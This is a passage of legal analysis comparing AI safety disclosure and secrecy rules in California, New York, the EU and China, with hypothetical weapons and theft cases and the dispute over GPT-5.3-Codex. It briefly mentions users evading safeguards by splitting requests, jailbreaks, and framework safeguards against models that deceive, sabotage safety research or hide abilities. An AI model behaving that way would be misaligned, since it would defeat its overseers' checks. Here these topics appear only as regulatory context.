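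California's exemption from its public records law, by contrast, covers whole reports. An internal-use summary therefore stays exempt even if it repeats a result that the developer has published. The exemption makes little difference to that result, but it protects the rest of the summary. In China, officials no longer have to protect a result as a commercial secret once it is published, but they might have to protect an unpublished question bank.

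If somebody steals a Model Report and posts it online, its trade secrets may eventually become so widely known that they lose protection. Until then, the directive prohibits people from using or disclosing a secret if they know, or should know, that it came from an unlawful disclosure. Article 78 also protects public security, so officials shouldn't repeat a leaked pathogen recipe even if it is already online.

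### One weapons finding under all four laws

Suppose a large American developer releases a model in March 2027. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice and, unusually, also offers a public chatbot in China. Before release, it finds that the model crosses the developer's own threshold for biological weapons. In a planning test with 150 questions, biology graduates score 71% with the model's help and 38% with only the internet. The developer got the best performance from the model by using its own combination of prompts and extra training. It also knows that users can sometimes get past the safeguards by splitting a request across several conversations.

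New York's rules give the same answers as California's for this example, so the two states share a column.

| Part of the finding | California and New York | EU | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headline result: the model crosses the threshold | Must publish in summary | Must report; must also publish at a high level if Measure 10.2 of the Code applies | Not required |
| Scores: 71% and 38% | Probably not required | Must report; may leave out of the public summary | Not required |
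| Test questions | Not required; may redact on security or trade secret grounds | Must report the tasks and at least five random samples; may leave out of the public summary | Not required, unless they are also in the filing's question bank |
| Elicitation method | Not required; may redact as a trade secret | Must report; may leave out of the public summary | Not required |
| Known safeguard weakness | Must publish in general terms if it affects the result of the assessment; may redact how to exploit it | Must report; may remove the details from the public summary | Not required as such, but filing tests may reveal it |

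The Californian disclosure in the first column is enough to make the headline result public everywhere. Once that page is online, neither the gap in the Chinese filing nor whether Measure 10.2 applies makes a difference in practice. If the developer used the Code's extension for the full Model Report, the headline result could be public for three weeks before the AI Office received the scores.

The scores, the questions and the elicitation method can all stay out of public view, but their legal protection varies. The method has the strongest claim to be a trade secret. The questions have a good claim too, partly because a test loses much of its value once other developers can train their models on it. The scores have the weakest claim, because a rival would learn little from a figure such as 71% except that the model has a capability its developer doesn't want it to have.

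Keeping the safeguard weakness confidential mainly protects the public rather than the developer's business, and the developer has less control over this secret than over the others. An independent researcher could find the same weakness and publish it, and redacting it from a transparency report would then no longer be necessary to protect anybody. The reason for redaction also mostly disappears if the developer fixes the weakness, although SB 53 doesn't expressly require the developer to restore the redacted text.

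The answer changes for a developer that neither California nor New York covers in full. A start-up with revenue below $500 million could leave the headline result out of its basic report, and a Chinese company whose model falls between the EU and state compute thresholds has no obligations under either state's law. If either company signed the Code and decided that publication wasn't "necessary" under Measure 10.2, it could disclose the headline result only to the AI Office.

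The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Monsanto* that a pesticide maker could sell only in foreign markets if it valued its data more than American sales. It would be difficult for a large AI developer based in San Francisco to avoid publication by keeping its model out of California. SB 53's definition of deployment doesn't specify where the customers must be, so a launch only in Europe would appear to trigger the duty to publish as well.

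### A serious incident under the same laws

A month after the release, thieves break into a server that runs the developer's Chinese service and copy the model's weights. They use the stolen model to disrupt a German hospital's computers, injuring two patients.

| Part of the incident | California and New York | EU | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The theft and the injuries | Must report | Must report | Must report the theft if it is severe enough under the network-incident rules |
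| How the thieves got in | Must report only as far as a short description requires | Must report, with a root cause analysis at the end | Probably must report |
| The stolen model's inputs and outputs | Not required | Must report in the final report, as far as the developer can get them | Not required |
| The developer's response | Not required | Must report | Probably must report |
| A public account of any of this | Not required | Not required by the incident rules | Not required |

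If a theft injures people, the deadlines for reporting it range from a few hours in China to 15 days in California, so four governments could know about it within about two weeks. The reports would be confidential, and neither the governments nor the developer would have to tell the public promptly. By contrast, California requires a public summary of a test in which volunteers plan an imaginary attack.

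The strongest argument for this arrangement is that an early public report could help other attackers before the developer has fixed the weakness, and could make companies slower to tell officials. After a year or two, neither reason justifies hiding the basic facts. Officials can publish anonymised totals by then, but neither California nor New York law requires the developer itself to publish an account once the danger has passed.

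The incident would probably become public anyway. The hospital's staff, patients or regulators could disclose it independently of the developer. A developer whose shares trade on a US exchange, such as Alphabet or Meta, must also generally disclose a cyber incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material. California's officials may also pass incident reports to the Legislature. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security, but the act leaves the decision to them.

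If the hospital then tells a newspaper that a stolen model caused the disruption, that fact is public in all four jurisdictions. Regulators who know the route the thieves took through the developer's network should continue to protect that information, because it hasn't been made public. The developer can refuse to answer questions, but SB 53 prohibits it from falsely denying the theft if the denial is materially misleading about how it manages catastrophic risk. This prohibition applies even if the developer reported the incident in confidence.

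### How readers can recover what a developer removed

A developer may publish two versions of the same document, one for California and New York and another for Europe. Readers who compare them can sometimes work out information that neither version gives alone.

In the weapons example, the Californian version might leave out the graduates' score but say that it was "30 points higher than with our previous model". If the European summary gave the previous model's score as 41%, anyone could work out that the new one is 71%. A lawyer who checked each document separately could miss this.

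California and New York require developers to describe their redactions, which makes it easier to find the redacted information in a version published elsewhere. A redaction in the Californian version can draw attention to the information it was meant to hide, because readers can see which paragraph to check in the European version and may find the missing sentence there.

The developer probably could not still claim the recovered score as a trade secret if the calculation takes a minute, because the score is then readily accessible. A training method may still qualify if a rival would need months of expert work to reconstruct it from scattered clues. Courts would probably also consider whether a company that published two inconsistent versions had taken reasonable steps to protect the secret.

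The simplest solution is to publish one version everywhere that meets the strictest law on each point. The Code's broader exception for commercial information is then little help for a result that California and New York require the developer to publish.

Explaining a redaction can also reveal information. A developer might write in its system card "we have removed details of our biological evaluations to protect public safety" or "we have removed the step at which the model's help made the greatest difference". An attacker who reads the second notice learns that such a step exists and that the developer considers it dangerous. Both state laws limit the explanation to what the underlying concern permits, so a developer may use the first notice.

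Even a vague notice can be informative. If a developer redacts its biology section on public safety grounds for one model but not for the five before it, readers will conclude that something changed. US intelligence agencies avoid this problem by refusing to confirm or deny that certain records exist, which works only if they also refuse when they have nothing to hide. A developer couldn't easily do the same under SB 53, which allows only "necessary" redactions. Removing harmless text from five reports to disguise the sixth would be hard to defend as necessary.

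Regulators can also use a summary published elsewhere to decide what to ask for. The AI Office may not receive a Model Report from a developer that hasn't signed the Code, but it can read in the Californian report that the model crossed a weapons threshold and then demand the evaluation results under the AI Act. The CAC can read the same report and use the test accounts it received with the filing to ask the model about pathogens. It is less clear whether Chinese officials could use their inspection powers to demand the results of a weapons test.

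California could benefit in the same way. If the developer's European summary describes an alarming test result that the Californian report omits, the Attorney General has good reason to investigate.

### Does forced publication take property or compel speech?

Some developers argue that governments have no right to force this kind of disclosure. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, is making that argument against a different Californian law, AB 2013, which covers training data rather than safety findings. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to systems made available since January 2022. It requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets, covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

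xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It regards the sources of its data, the amount of data it uses and the way each dataset serves the model's purpose as trade secrets, and argues that publishing them would give their value away without compensation, according to Mondaq's *XAI Challenges California's Training Data Transparency Act*. The complaint calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026).

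California can cite *Monsanto* in response. The Supreme Court found no taking of data submitted after the 1978 amendments, because Monsanto knew when it applied for registration that the EPA could disclose them. xAI likewise knows what AB 2013 requires when it offers a new model to Californians. But Monsanto received a government registration in return for its data, and AB 2013 offers xAI nothing comparable. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Court held that selling ordinary produce isn't a special benefit that the government can make conditional on giving up property. It distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that raisins are not dangerous pesticides. How dangerous a chatbot is may therefore be important for these laws, and a model that can help with a biological weapon is clearly closer to a pesticide than to a raisin.

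Models released before Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024 are a harder case, since their developers had no notice of the law. In *Monsanto*, the Court found that disclosure could be a taking for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential. It found no taking for data submitted before 1972, when there was no such guarantee and the industry was already the subject of public concern and significant regulation. California never promised AI developers confidentiality, which helps the state, but AI was much less regulated in 2022 than pesticides were in 1972. Justice O'Connor disagreed with the majority about the pre-1972 data because she thought a general criminal law against officials disclosing trade secrets had given Monsanto good reason to expect confidentiality.

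Developers can also cite a 2002 decision by a federal appeals court in Boston. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to give the state each brand's ingredients for possible publication, and the court held that this would take the companies' trade secrets without compensation. A disclosure law can therefore be struck down even when the state has a serious health reason for it.

AB 2013 may not require companies to reveal any trade secrets. According to Mondaq, xAI acknowledges in its complaint that the law doesn't explain how detailed a "high-level" summary must be. California could reply that xAI may write in general terms and keep the valuable details confidential. xAI argues that this uncertainty makes the law unconstitutionally vague, since a company can't tell how little it may safely disclose.

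xAI's other main claim is that AB 2013 forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. It argues that the law was meant to help identify and mitigate bias, and that courts should therefore apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. In its reply of July 2026, California called the required disclosures "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Courts give states more freedom to regulate commercial speech. Under a Supreme Court decision of 1985, a state can generally make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their products if the duty reasonably serves a state interest and isn't unduly burdensome.

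The Knight Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends free speech against governments, argues in a court brief that large technology companies control access to information about how their systems work, and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

One of xAI's arguments would help a government defend the publication of safety results. According to the complaint, consumers care much more about how a product performs than about the datasets behind it. A finding that a model can help with a weapon, or that its safeguards often fail, is about how the product performs.

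On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's lawsuit against it continues, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). He didn't rule that the law is constitutional (Mondaq, *When Courts Become the Regulator*). xAI appealed and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026).

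The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. There was no sign of a ruling by late November. Judges' questions do not reliably predict their votes, and this appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now.

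A victory for xAI wouldn't automatically endanger SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Both let developers redact trade secrets, which removes most of the property argument. The speech argument could matter more. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled for X Corp., the social media company, against a California law that made platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. The court found that the reports would probably force companies to express views on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that "catastrophic risk" is equally controversial. The state would answer that SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds and only makes them summarise the results of their own tests. That answer seems stronger for a test score than for a general judgement about how likely a catastrophe is.

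Timing matters because a court can't make published information secret again. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that a lower court had been wrong to block the pesticide law, since the company could claim compensation afterwards. A developer that published under protest and later won might get money, but it would have to prove what the secret had been worth, and its rivals would still know the secret.

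## Can one country's law forbid what another requires a developer to publish?

In principle it can, but a short public summary would create such a conflict only in unusual circumstances. The most likely source is China's secrecy law. If Chinese officials classified a finding as a state secret, a Chinese developer could not lawfully publish it to comply with California's SB 53, which has no exception for foreign law. Confidential reports are more likely to cause a conflict, because another Chinese law forbids companies to give even harmless data to foreign enforcement bodies without permission.

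### China's state secrets law

China revised its state secrets law in February 2024, with effect from 1 May. *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (Ross, 2024) reports that the revision kept the original definition of a state secret, which covers a broad range of topics. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (National People's Congress, 2024) defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, is identified as secret through legal procedures, and may be known only to a limited number of people for a limited time. State secrets can arise in fields including defence, the economy, and science and technology.

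A result about biological weapons or cyberattacks could fall under the science and technology category, but it becomes a state secret only if someone with the power to classify it does so. The full Chinese text, in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), gives that power to central, provincial and city-level bodies and to organisations they authorise, so an ordinary AI company doesn't have it.

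There are several ways in which an evaluation result could still become secret:

- A state laboratory supplies classified material for the test, and the result takes on the classification of that material.
- The developer also does secret work, for instance for the armed forces, and has its own classification officer.
- An official body produces the result in its own tests of the model and classifies it.
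- An organisation that handles secrets isn't sure about a result and asks the national or provincial secrecy department, which decides.

The law also addresses data that become secret only when combined. For example, a table comparing the weapons abilities of 20 Chinese models might be secret even if a single model's score is not.

Many of the detailed duties in China's state secrets law, such as reviewing information for secrets before publication, apply only to government bodies and organisations that handle state secrets. The 2024 changes mainly affect the same group, according to Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*. A company that only makes a consumer chatbot probably isn't in that group. But all enterprises and citizens must keep state secrets, so even that company couldn't publish a result it knew officials had classified.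 Depending on the level of secrecy, classification normally lasts up to 10, 20 or 30 years, which is much longer than most models stay in use.

Under China's Criminal Law, illegally supplying state secrets or "intelligence" to foreign organisations can bring life imprisonment, or a death sentence if the harm is particularly grave. The courts have interpreted "intelligence" to include some unpublished information that nobody has classified. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the sale of a database of Chinese oil wells. His defenders said that officials classified the database only after the sale. A developer's lawyers in Beijing might therefore advise against publishing a frightening result even if it is unclassified.

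The revised law also mentions "work secrets", which are matters that aren't state secrets but could do some harm if leaked. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* criticises the lack of a clear definition. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the category mainly concerns government bodies and doesn't extend to businesses generally. The law's wording supports Geopolitechs, since it refers to matters that these bodies produce or obtain while performing their functions. A CAC official's notes on testing a chatbot might be a work secret, but the developer's own test results are not.

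Article 4 of the law requires disclosure of matters that "laws and administrative regulations" require to be disclosed. In Chinese statutes, that phrase refers to Chinese legislation, so a developer that cited SB 53 under Article 4 would almost certainly lose.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials have ever classified an AI evaluation, because the result would stay unpublished and the decision to classify it quite possibly would too.

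### Giving data to foreign authorities

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law has a much wider scope. It forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored in mainland China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) defines "data" as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so even a routine evaluation result qualifies.

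Posting a transparency report probably doesn't count as giving data to a foreign enforcement body, even though California's Attorney General can read the page. The law's definition of data handling lists "provision" and "disclosure" as separate activities, and Article 36 restricts only provision, and only to a particular kind of recipient, while a web page is addressed to everyone. If Article 36 covered web pages, a Chinese company would also need approval for every press release.

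Confidential reports are different, because the developer sends them to a particular authority. Whether Article 36 applies then depends on who that authority is:

- California's Attorney General, who can sue developers, is plainly a law enforcement body.
- The European Commission probably is too. It can investigate developers and fine them, and the Chinese term for law enforcement commonly includes regulators that enforce administrative rules.
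- New York's DIGIT is a closer case. It can penalise a developer over its disclosure statement, but only the state's Attorney General can sue over safety failures.
- California's Office of Emergency Services is the least likely to count, since it receives reports under SB 53 but can't impose penalties.

The first sentence of Article 36 concerns foreign requests, but the ban is in a separate sentence that doesn't mention them, both in DigiChina's translation and in the official English wording that China Justice Observer reproduces. A developer could argue that the ban covers only answers to such requests and not routine reports that a statute requires, but a cautious company would assume that it covers both.

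Article 36 sets no deadline for the Chinese authorities to decide, while New York will require an incident report within 72 hours. A developer could therefore miss New York's deadline even if it eventually gets permission.

Storing evaluation records outside China from the start would avoid much of the problem, since Article 36 covers only data stored on the mainland. A developer could, for example, run its tests in Singapore and keep the records there. Moving existing records out is riskier because the Data Security Law restricts exports of "important data", which regulators define in catalogues, and has stricter rules for "core" data related to national security. If a catalogue listed weapons evaluations of frontier models, a developer might need approval even to put a summary on a website that foreigners can read.

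A company that breaches Article 36 faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine rises to between 1 million and 5 million yuan (about $700,000 at most) and the company can lose its business licence. Responsible staff can be fined as well.

Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) classes Article 36 as a blocking statute, a law that stops people in its own country from cooperating with foreign authorities. It also mentions Commerce Ministry rules against the unjustified application of foreign laws outside their own territory. Those rules were written for measures such as US sanctions that stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries. A duty to publish a safety summary doesn't restrict trade in that way, so the rules seem a poor fit.

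### Software flaws

In July 2021 three Chinese authorities, including the CAC, issued rules on security vulnerabilities in "network products", according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). The rules took effect that September, and *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still lists them among China's cybersecurity laws.

China's rules on security flaws in network products cover hardware and software, according to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021). A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. People and organisations that look for flaws may not publish one before the product's maker has fixed it, unless they assess it jointly with the maker and involve the authorities. They also may not give undisclosed information about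 a flaw to anyone overseas except the maker.

Whether these rules apply to an AI evaluation depends on what the test found. Suppose a Chinese developer tests its new model's hacking ability, and the model discovers 14 unknown flaws in a popular web browser. These are ordinary software vulnerabilities, and the developer has arguably become an organisation that looks for them. It can't post the details or send them to a foreign regulator before the browser's maker has fixed the flaws. But California requires only a summary. The developer can obey both laws by writing "The model found previously unknown flaws in widely used software", because that doesn't reveal the details of any flaw.

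The EU's Code of Practice is harder to reconcile with the vulnerability rules because a Model Report must include randomly chosen samples of the model's outputs, and one of them might be a working attack on the unpatched browser. The developer could wait for the fix before releasing the model, or remove the sample under the Code's exception for national security laws, if that exception covers the vulnerability rules. It may not, because the rules' purpose is cybersecurity, which only partly overlaps with national security.

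A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, is harder to classify. The Strategist's *China’s vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* quotes a definition of vulnerabilities as "weaknesses or flaws" in software, hardware or organisational processes, and a jailbreak could fit that. But Duan and Xie's summary lists the ban on telling foreigners among the duties of people who search for flaws, not those of product makers. A developer that describes a weakness in its own model therefore has a good argument that the ban doesn't apply to it. The ban is more likely to apply to an outside tester in Shanghai who finds the same jailbreak.

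A model that can help with a biological weapon is dangerous because it works properly and gives useful answers, so this ability isn't a vulnerability in any normal sense.

The rules also forbid publishing vulnerabilities during major national events without police approval. This could delay a report, but California's transparency report is due only when a model is released, and the developer chooses the release date.

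### Secrecy in the United States

American secrecy laws mostly don't conflict with SB 53, because developers may redact what federal law requires them to withhold.

Under the executive order on classification, the US government can classify only information that it owns, controls or has had produced for it. The results of a private developer's test of its own model normally fit none of these categories. They could become classified if a federal laboratory took part in the test or supplied secret questions. But under the Atomic Energy Act, at least as the government reads it, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone produces it. If a model wrote a plausible weapon design during a private test, the developer might have to treat the output as secret even though no official had seen it. The developer could redact the design from its transparency report.

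Export controls restrict sending certain technology abroad, but the main rules on technology with both civilian and military uses exclude published information, with narrow exceptions. A web page that anyone can read without restriction counts as published. A confidential report can therefore be harder to send abroad than a public one. For example, a detailed transcript about growing a pathogen, sent privately to Brussels, is an export of unpublished technology. It may need a licence, depending on the material and the destination, but a developer shouldn't post the transcript online to avoid that requirement.

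The separate rules on military technology also exclude information in the public domain, but the State Department has said that a company may need permission to make information public in the first place. This makes little difference under SB 53, because these rules are also federal law and developers can redact information to comply with them.

Confidentiality terms in federal testing agreements are contractual obligations rather than laws. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. It didn't publish the terms. Such agreements often restrict what the agency may reveal about the company, which leaves the company free to publish. An agreement would conflict with a legal duty to publish only if it restricted what the developer may reveal.

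SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so the developer is excused only from the duties that conflict. If a contract forbids the developer to reveal one classified cyber test, the developer must still summarise its other tests.

The act doesn't define "strictly", but the word suggests that the developer must be unable to obey both:

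| Term in a contract | Does SB 53 give way? |
| --- | --- |
| The developer may not reveal the result of a federal test | Yes, for that result |
| The developer may not reveal the agency's test questions | Probably not, because a summary can leave them out |
| The agency gets 30 days to review a draft before publication | Not if the developer can send the draft in time |
| The agency may not reveal the developer's trade secrets | No |
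| An outside evaluator promises an agency secrecy, and the developer promises nothing | No, because the developer isn't a party |

The clause applies to the whole act, so in theory a federal contract could also override the ban on silencing employees who want to warn the state. Federal whistleblower law might still protect those employees. The clause also doesn't require the contract to predate the finding, so a developer could get an embarrassing result and then sign a contract with a willing agency. A court might refuse to recognise a contract made only to hide a result, but the text doesn't address this.

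New York has no such clause, and its provision allowing redactions on federal-law grounds doesn't obviously cover contracts. A developer could argue that the US Constitution stops a state from interfering with federal contracts in this way. That argument is plausible but untested, so relying on it would be risky.

### The missing exception for foreign law

SB 53 allows redactions needed to comply with "any federal or state law", which almost certainly excludes foreign law. The same clause limits its national security ground to the security "of the United States", although the drafters could have included other countries' interests. Courts must interpret the act liberally to further its purposes, which is a reason to read its exceptions narrowly. The act also makes its duties "cumulative" with duties under other laws. If those include foreign laws, a company facing conflicting laws in two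 countries must obey both.

Suppose a Chinese developer with $3 billion in revenue has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and is about to offer it to customers in California. A Chinese state laboratory helped with the model's weapons test and supplied classified questions about pathogens. The model crossed the developer's threshold, and a ministry has classified that result for 20 years. California law requires the developer to publish a summary of the result because its published framework includes the test.

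The trade secret ground could cover the methods, but a bad result seldom qualifies as a trade secret. The cybersecurity ground doesn't apply, because the developer's cybersecurity isn't at stake. The public safety ground is more promising, because the act doesn't limit it to the public in California. But it normally covers only the dangerous details, and the ministry classified the headline result. The ground for American national security might cover the same technical details, but it wouldn't cover China's interest in keeping its rivals ignorant.

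So the developer can redact nearly everything except the sentence that it most needs to redact.

If the developer said only that it had completed its biological assessments, it would omit the required result and might breach the ban on misleading statements. Readers would assume that the assessments had found nothing serious, and a developer that knew the true result would struggle to claim good faith. An honest notice of redaction is also risky. If the developer wrote that Chinese law prevented it from publishing the biology result, it would be relying on a ground that California doesn't accept, and it might publicly reveal that a secret result exists.

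The developer has better options before the test than after it. It could keep classified material out of the tests in its framework and let the state laboratory run its own separate test. SB 53 requires summaries only of assessments under the framework, so the developer arguably wouldn't have to summarize the laboratory's result. Separating the tests wouldn't help if the developer's own test reached the same conclusion and officials classified that conclusion. The developer could also ask the ministry to declassify one sentence before the model's release. If the ministry refused, the developer could withhold the model.

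This may not be a direct conflict, because a company doesn't have to sell a model in California, and one that doesn't release the model breaks neither law. But SB 53's definition of deployment has no geographical limit. If the act applies to the developer, keeping the model out of California might not be enough, and the developer would have to give up releasing it anywhere. Most people would call it a real conflict if a developer had to cancel a launch over one sentence.

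The result would be different in the EU, where the Code's exception for national security laws lets a developer leave a Chinese state secret out of a Model Report. California's drafters could have written a similar exception while requiring developers to tell the state government confidentially that they had left something out.

### What US courts do with a party caught between two laws

The leading American cases are about evidence in lawsuits. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss holding company sued to recover property that the US government had seized during the Second World War. The trial judge ordered it to produce a Swiss bank's records, which Swiss authorities forbade under their secrecy laws. The company obtained waivers and permission to produce more than 190,000 documents, but the judge dismissed its case because some records were still missing. The Supreme Court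 agreed that the judge could order production, but held that he should not have dismissed the case, because the company had acted in good faith and had been unable to comply. The gaps in its evidence could still hurt the company at trial.

*Aérospatiale*, decided in 1987, arose from the crash of a French-built light aircraft in Iowa. The French manufacturers refused to hand over documents, citing an international convention on evidence and a French blocking statute that made it a crime to comply. The US Supreme Court held that such a statute doesn't take away an American court's power to order production. Judges should weigh factors such as how important and specific the request is, where the information came from, whether it is available by other means, and each country's interests.

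In 1992 the Ninth Circuit applied this test to Chinese secrecy law and upheld an order to disclose. Beijing Ever Bright, a Chinese state-owned company that owed money under an American judgment, had refused to reveal its assets because Chinese officials told it that the information was a state secret. The court also upheld contempt fines of $10,000 a day.

These rulings apply only partly to a duty to publish. In a lawsuit, the judge decides what a party must produce and can narrow the order or keep the documents under seal. SB 53 itself sets out what a developer must publish and does not direct courts to weigh foreign interests, and published information cannot be kept under seal. Publication therefore harms foreign interests in secrecy more than most evidence orders do, which favours the developer, but the court has less freedom to limit that harm.

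*Rogers* is most useful for arguing about the size of the penalty. The penalty under SB 53 depends on how severe the violation is, so a developer could argue that its violation wasn't severe if it had asked the ministry for permission, published everything else and kept records of its efforts. Its case would be much weaker if it had stayed silent and mentioned Chinese law only after the Attorney General sued. *Rogers* interpreted the rules of federal courts, and California's Attorney General would probably sue in a state court, which could find *Rogers* persuasive but wouldn't be bound by it.

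*Aérospatiale* suggests that courts would give a specific classification order more weight than a general ban like Article 36. Courts are unlikely to defer much to a rule that covers every record in the country, regardless of the record's content.

Cases about conduct are closer to a publication duty than cases about evidence. In 1993, in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California*, the Supreme Court found no true conflict between British and American law because a company could comply with both. British law allowed what American law prohibited, but didn't require it. In 2021 a federal appeals court in New York threw out a $147 million judgment against Chinese makers of vitamin C because it found that Chinese law had required them to fix export prices. This ruling is the best precedent for the developer with the classified result, but the court was deciding how far a federal antitrust law should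 reach, and a California court might not read a state disclosure law the same way.

California once required insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors make claims. In 2003 the US Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four because it interfered with the president's agreements with European governments on the same subject. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, but a Chinese developer would have to show that the disclosure duty obstructs a particular federal policy, not just that the duty conflicts with Chinese law.

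Regulators are less tolerant of companies that withhold documents to comply with foreign law than these cases might suggest. In January 2014 a judge at the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered a six-month ban on the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting firms, which had refused to hand over audit papers because of Chinese secrecy rules. The firms settled a year later for $500,000 each, before the ban took effect. They could easily pay that sum, and a developer with $3 billion in revenue could just as easily pay a $1 million penalty in California. It would choose to do so if its managers could go to prison in China for publishing.

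### Ranking the conflicts

In the table, a conflict is "actual" if the laws as written already contradict each other in situations that could easily arise. It is "possible" if it depends on a further official decision or an unsettled question of interpretation, and "apparent" if an exception or careful drafting removes it.

| Required disclosure | Law or contract against it | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
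| Evaluation records stored in China that California's Attorney General or the European Commission demands | Data Security Law, Article 36 | Actual, unless China approves |
| Public summary in California or New York of a result that Chinese officials have classified | State secrets law | Possible; actual once officials classify such a result |
| Incident report to California or New York, using records stored in China | Data Security Law, Article 36 | Possible |
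| EU Model Report with a sample that exposes an unfixed software flaw | Vulnerability rules | Possible |
| Public summary in New York of a test that a federal contract keeps secret | The contract | Possible |
| Public summary in California of the same test | The contract | Apparent |
| Public summary of an unclassified result from records stored in China | Data Security Law, Article 36 | Apparent |
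| Public summary of a model's hacking ability | Vulnerability rules | Apparent |
| Public summary of a test that includes US classified or export-controlled details | Federal law | Apparent |

Only one conflict is ranked as actual, and it concerns a confidential demand rather than a duty to publish. An American developer can ignore all the Chinese rows if it has no staff, testers or records in China. A Chinese developer that sells abroad has to consider them, and it may not know its legal position until a ministry answers its letter.

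## What have developers published and withheld under these laws so far?

Since January 2026, outsiders have been able to use the documents that SB 53 makes public to check whether at least one large developer has kept its promises. The public has learned nothing so far from the law's confidential incident reports, and the best-known incident of the year apparently didn't require one. People learned about that incident from the victim, OpenAI's voluntary statements and journalists.

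### The Code's signatories and the frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but that chapter contains the Model Report and the incident deadlines, so xAI must give the AI Office the same findings as a full signatory. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, so it still has the Act's own duties but has made no commitment to publish a safety summary in Europe. California's publication requirements don't depend on a signature, so Meta can't avoid them by refusing to sign.

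According to a European Commission FAQ, most of the relevant developers have signed, and the AI Office has received information from developers since 2025 and held technical talks with them about compliance. Those talks were private, so outsiders can't tell which developers changed their testing as a result.

The Code and SB 53 call for similar frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models, marks which clauses come from each. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the Code. In November, after California had passed SB 53, METR added a section on risk reports about internal use and a log of changes. It also quoted the law's requirement that developers describe how they use national and international standards.

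Most of the template still comes from the Code, including the estimates of when the developer will reach higher risk tiers. It also covers harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't list manipulation, so a framework written only for California could omit it. (METR warns that its template may not fully comply with either set of rules.)

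A developer can also keep its legally required framework separate from its voluntary promises. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and similar laws, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is harder to enforce under SB 53, although a false statement about it could still violate the ban on misleading claims.

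### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). This means OpenAI considered the model good enough at coding to help cause significant cyber harm.

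OpenAI also stated that the model had not shown "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over extended periods. It based this on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and says it does not yet have a definitive way to measure such autonomy. The system card therefore gives readers the result and the reason for it, as SB 53 seems to intend, but they have to trust OpenAI's staff for part of the reasoning.

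The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 by not following its own framework. The framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Midas saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident of its compliance. It said the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk coincides with long-range autonomy. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify its meaning. Midas answered that OpenAI couldn't rule out such autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and saw no ambiguity.

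The concession helps OpenAI only partly, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework. It might protect what OpenAI wrote in the card. If the card materially changed the framework, OpenAI also had 30 days to publish the revised version with a justification. A clarification wouldn't trigger that duty, so any developer in this position would prefer to call the change a clarification. A court would have to compare the old wording with the new explanation to decide which it was.

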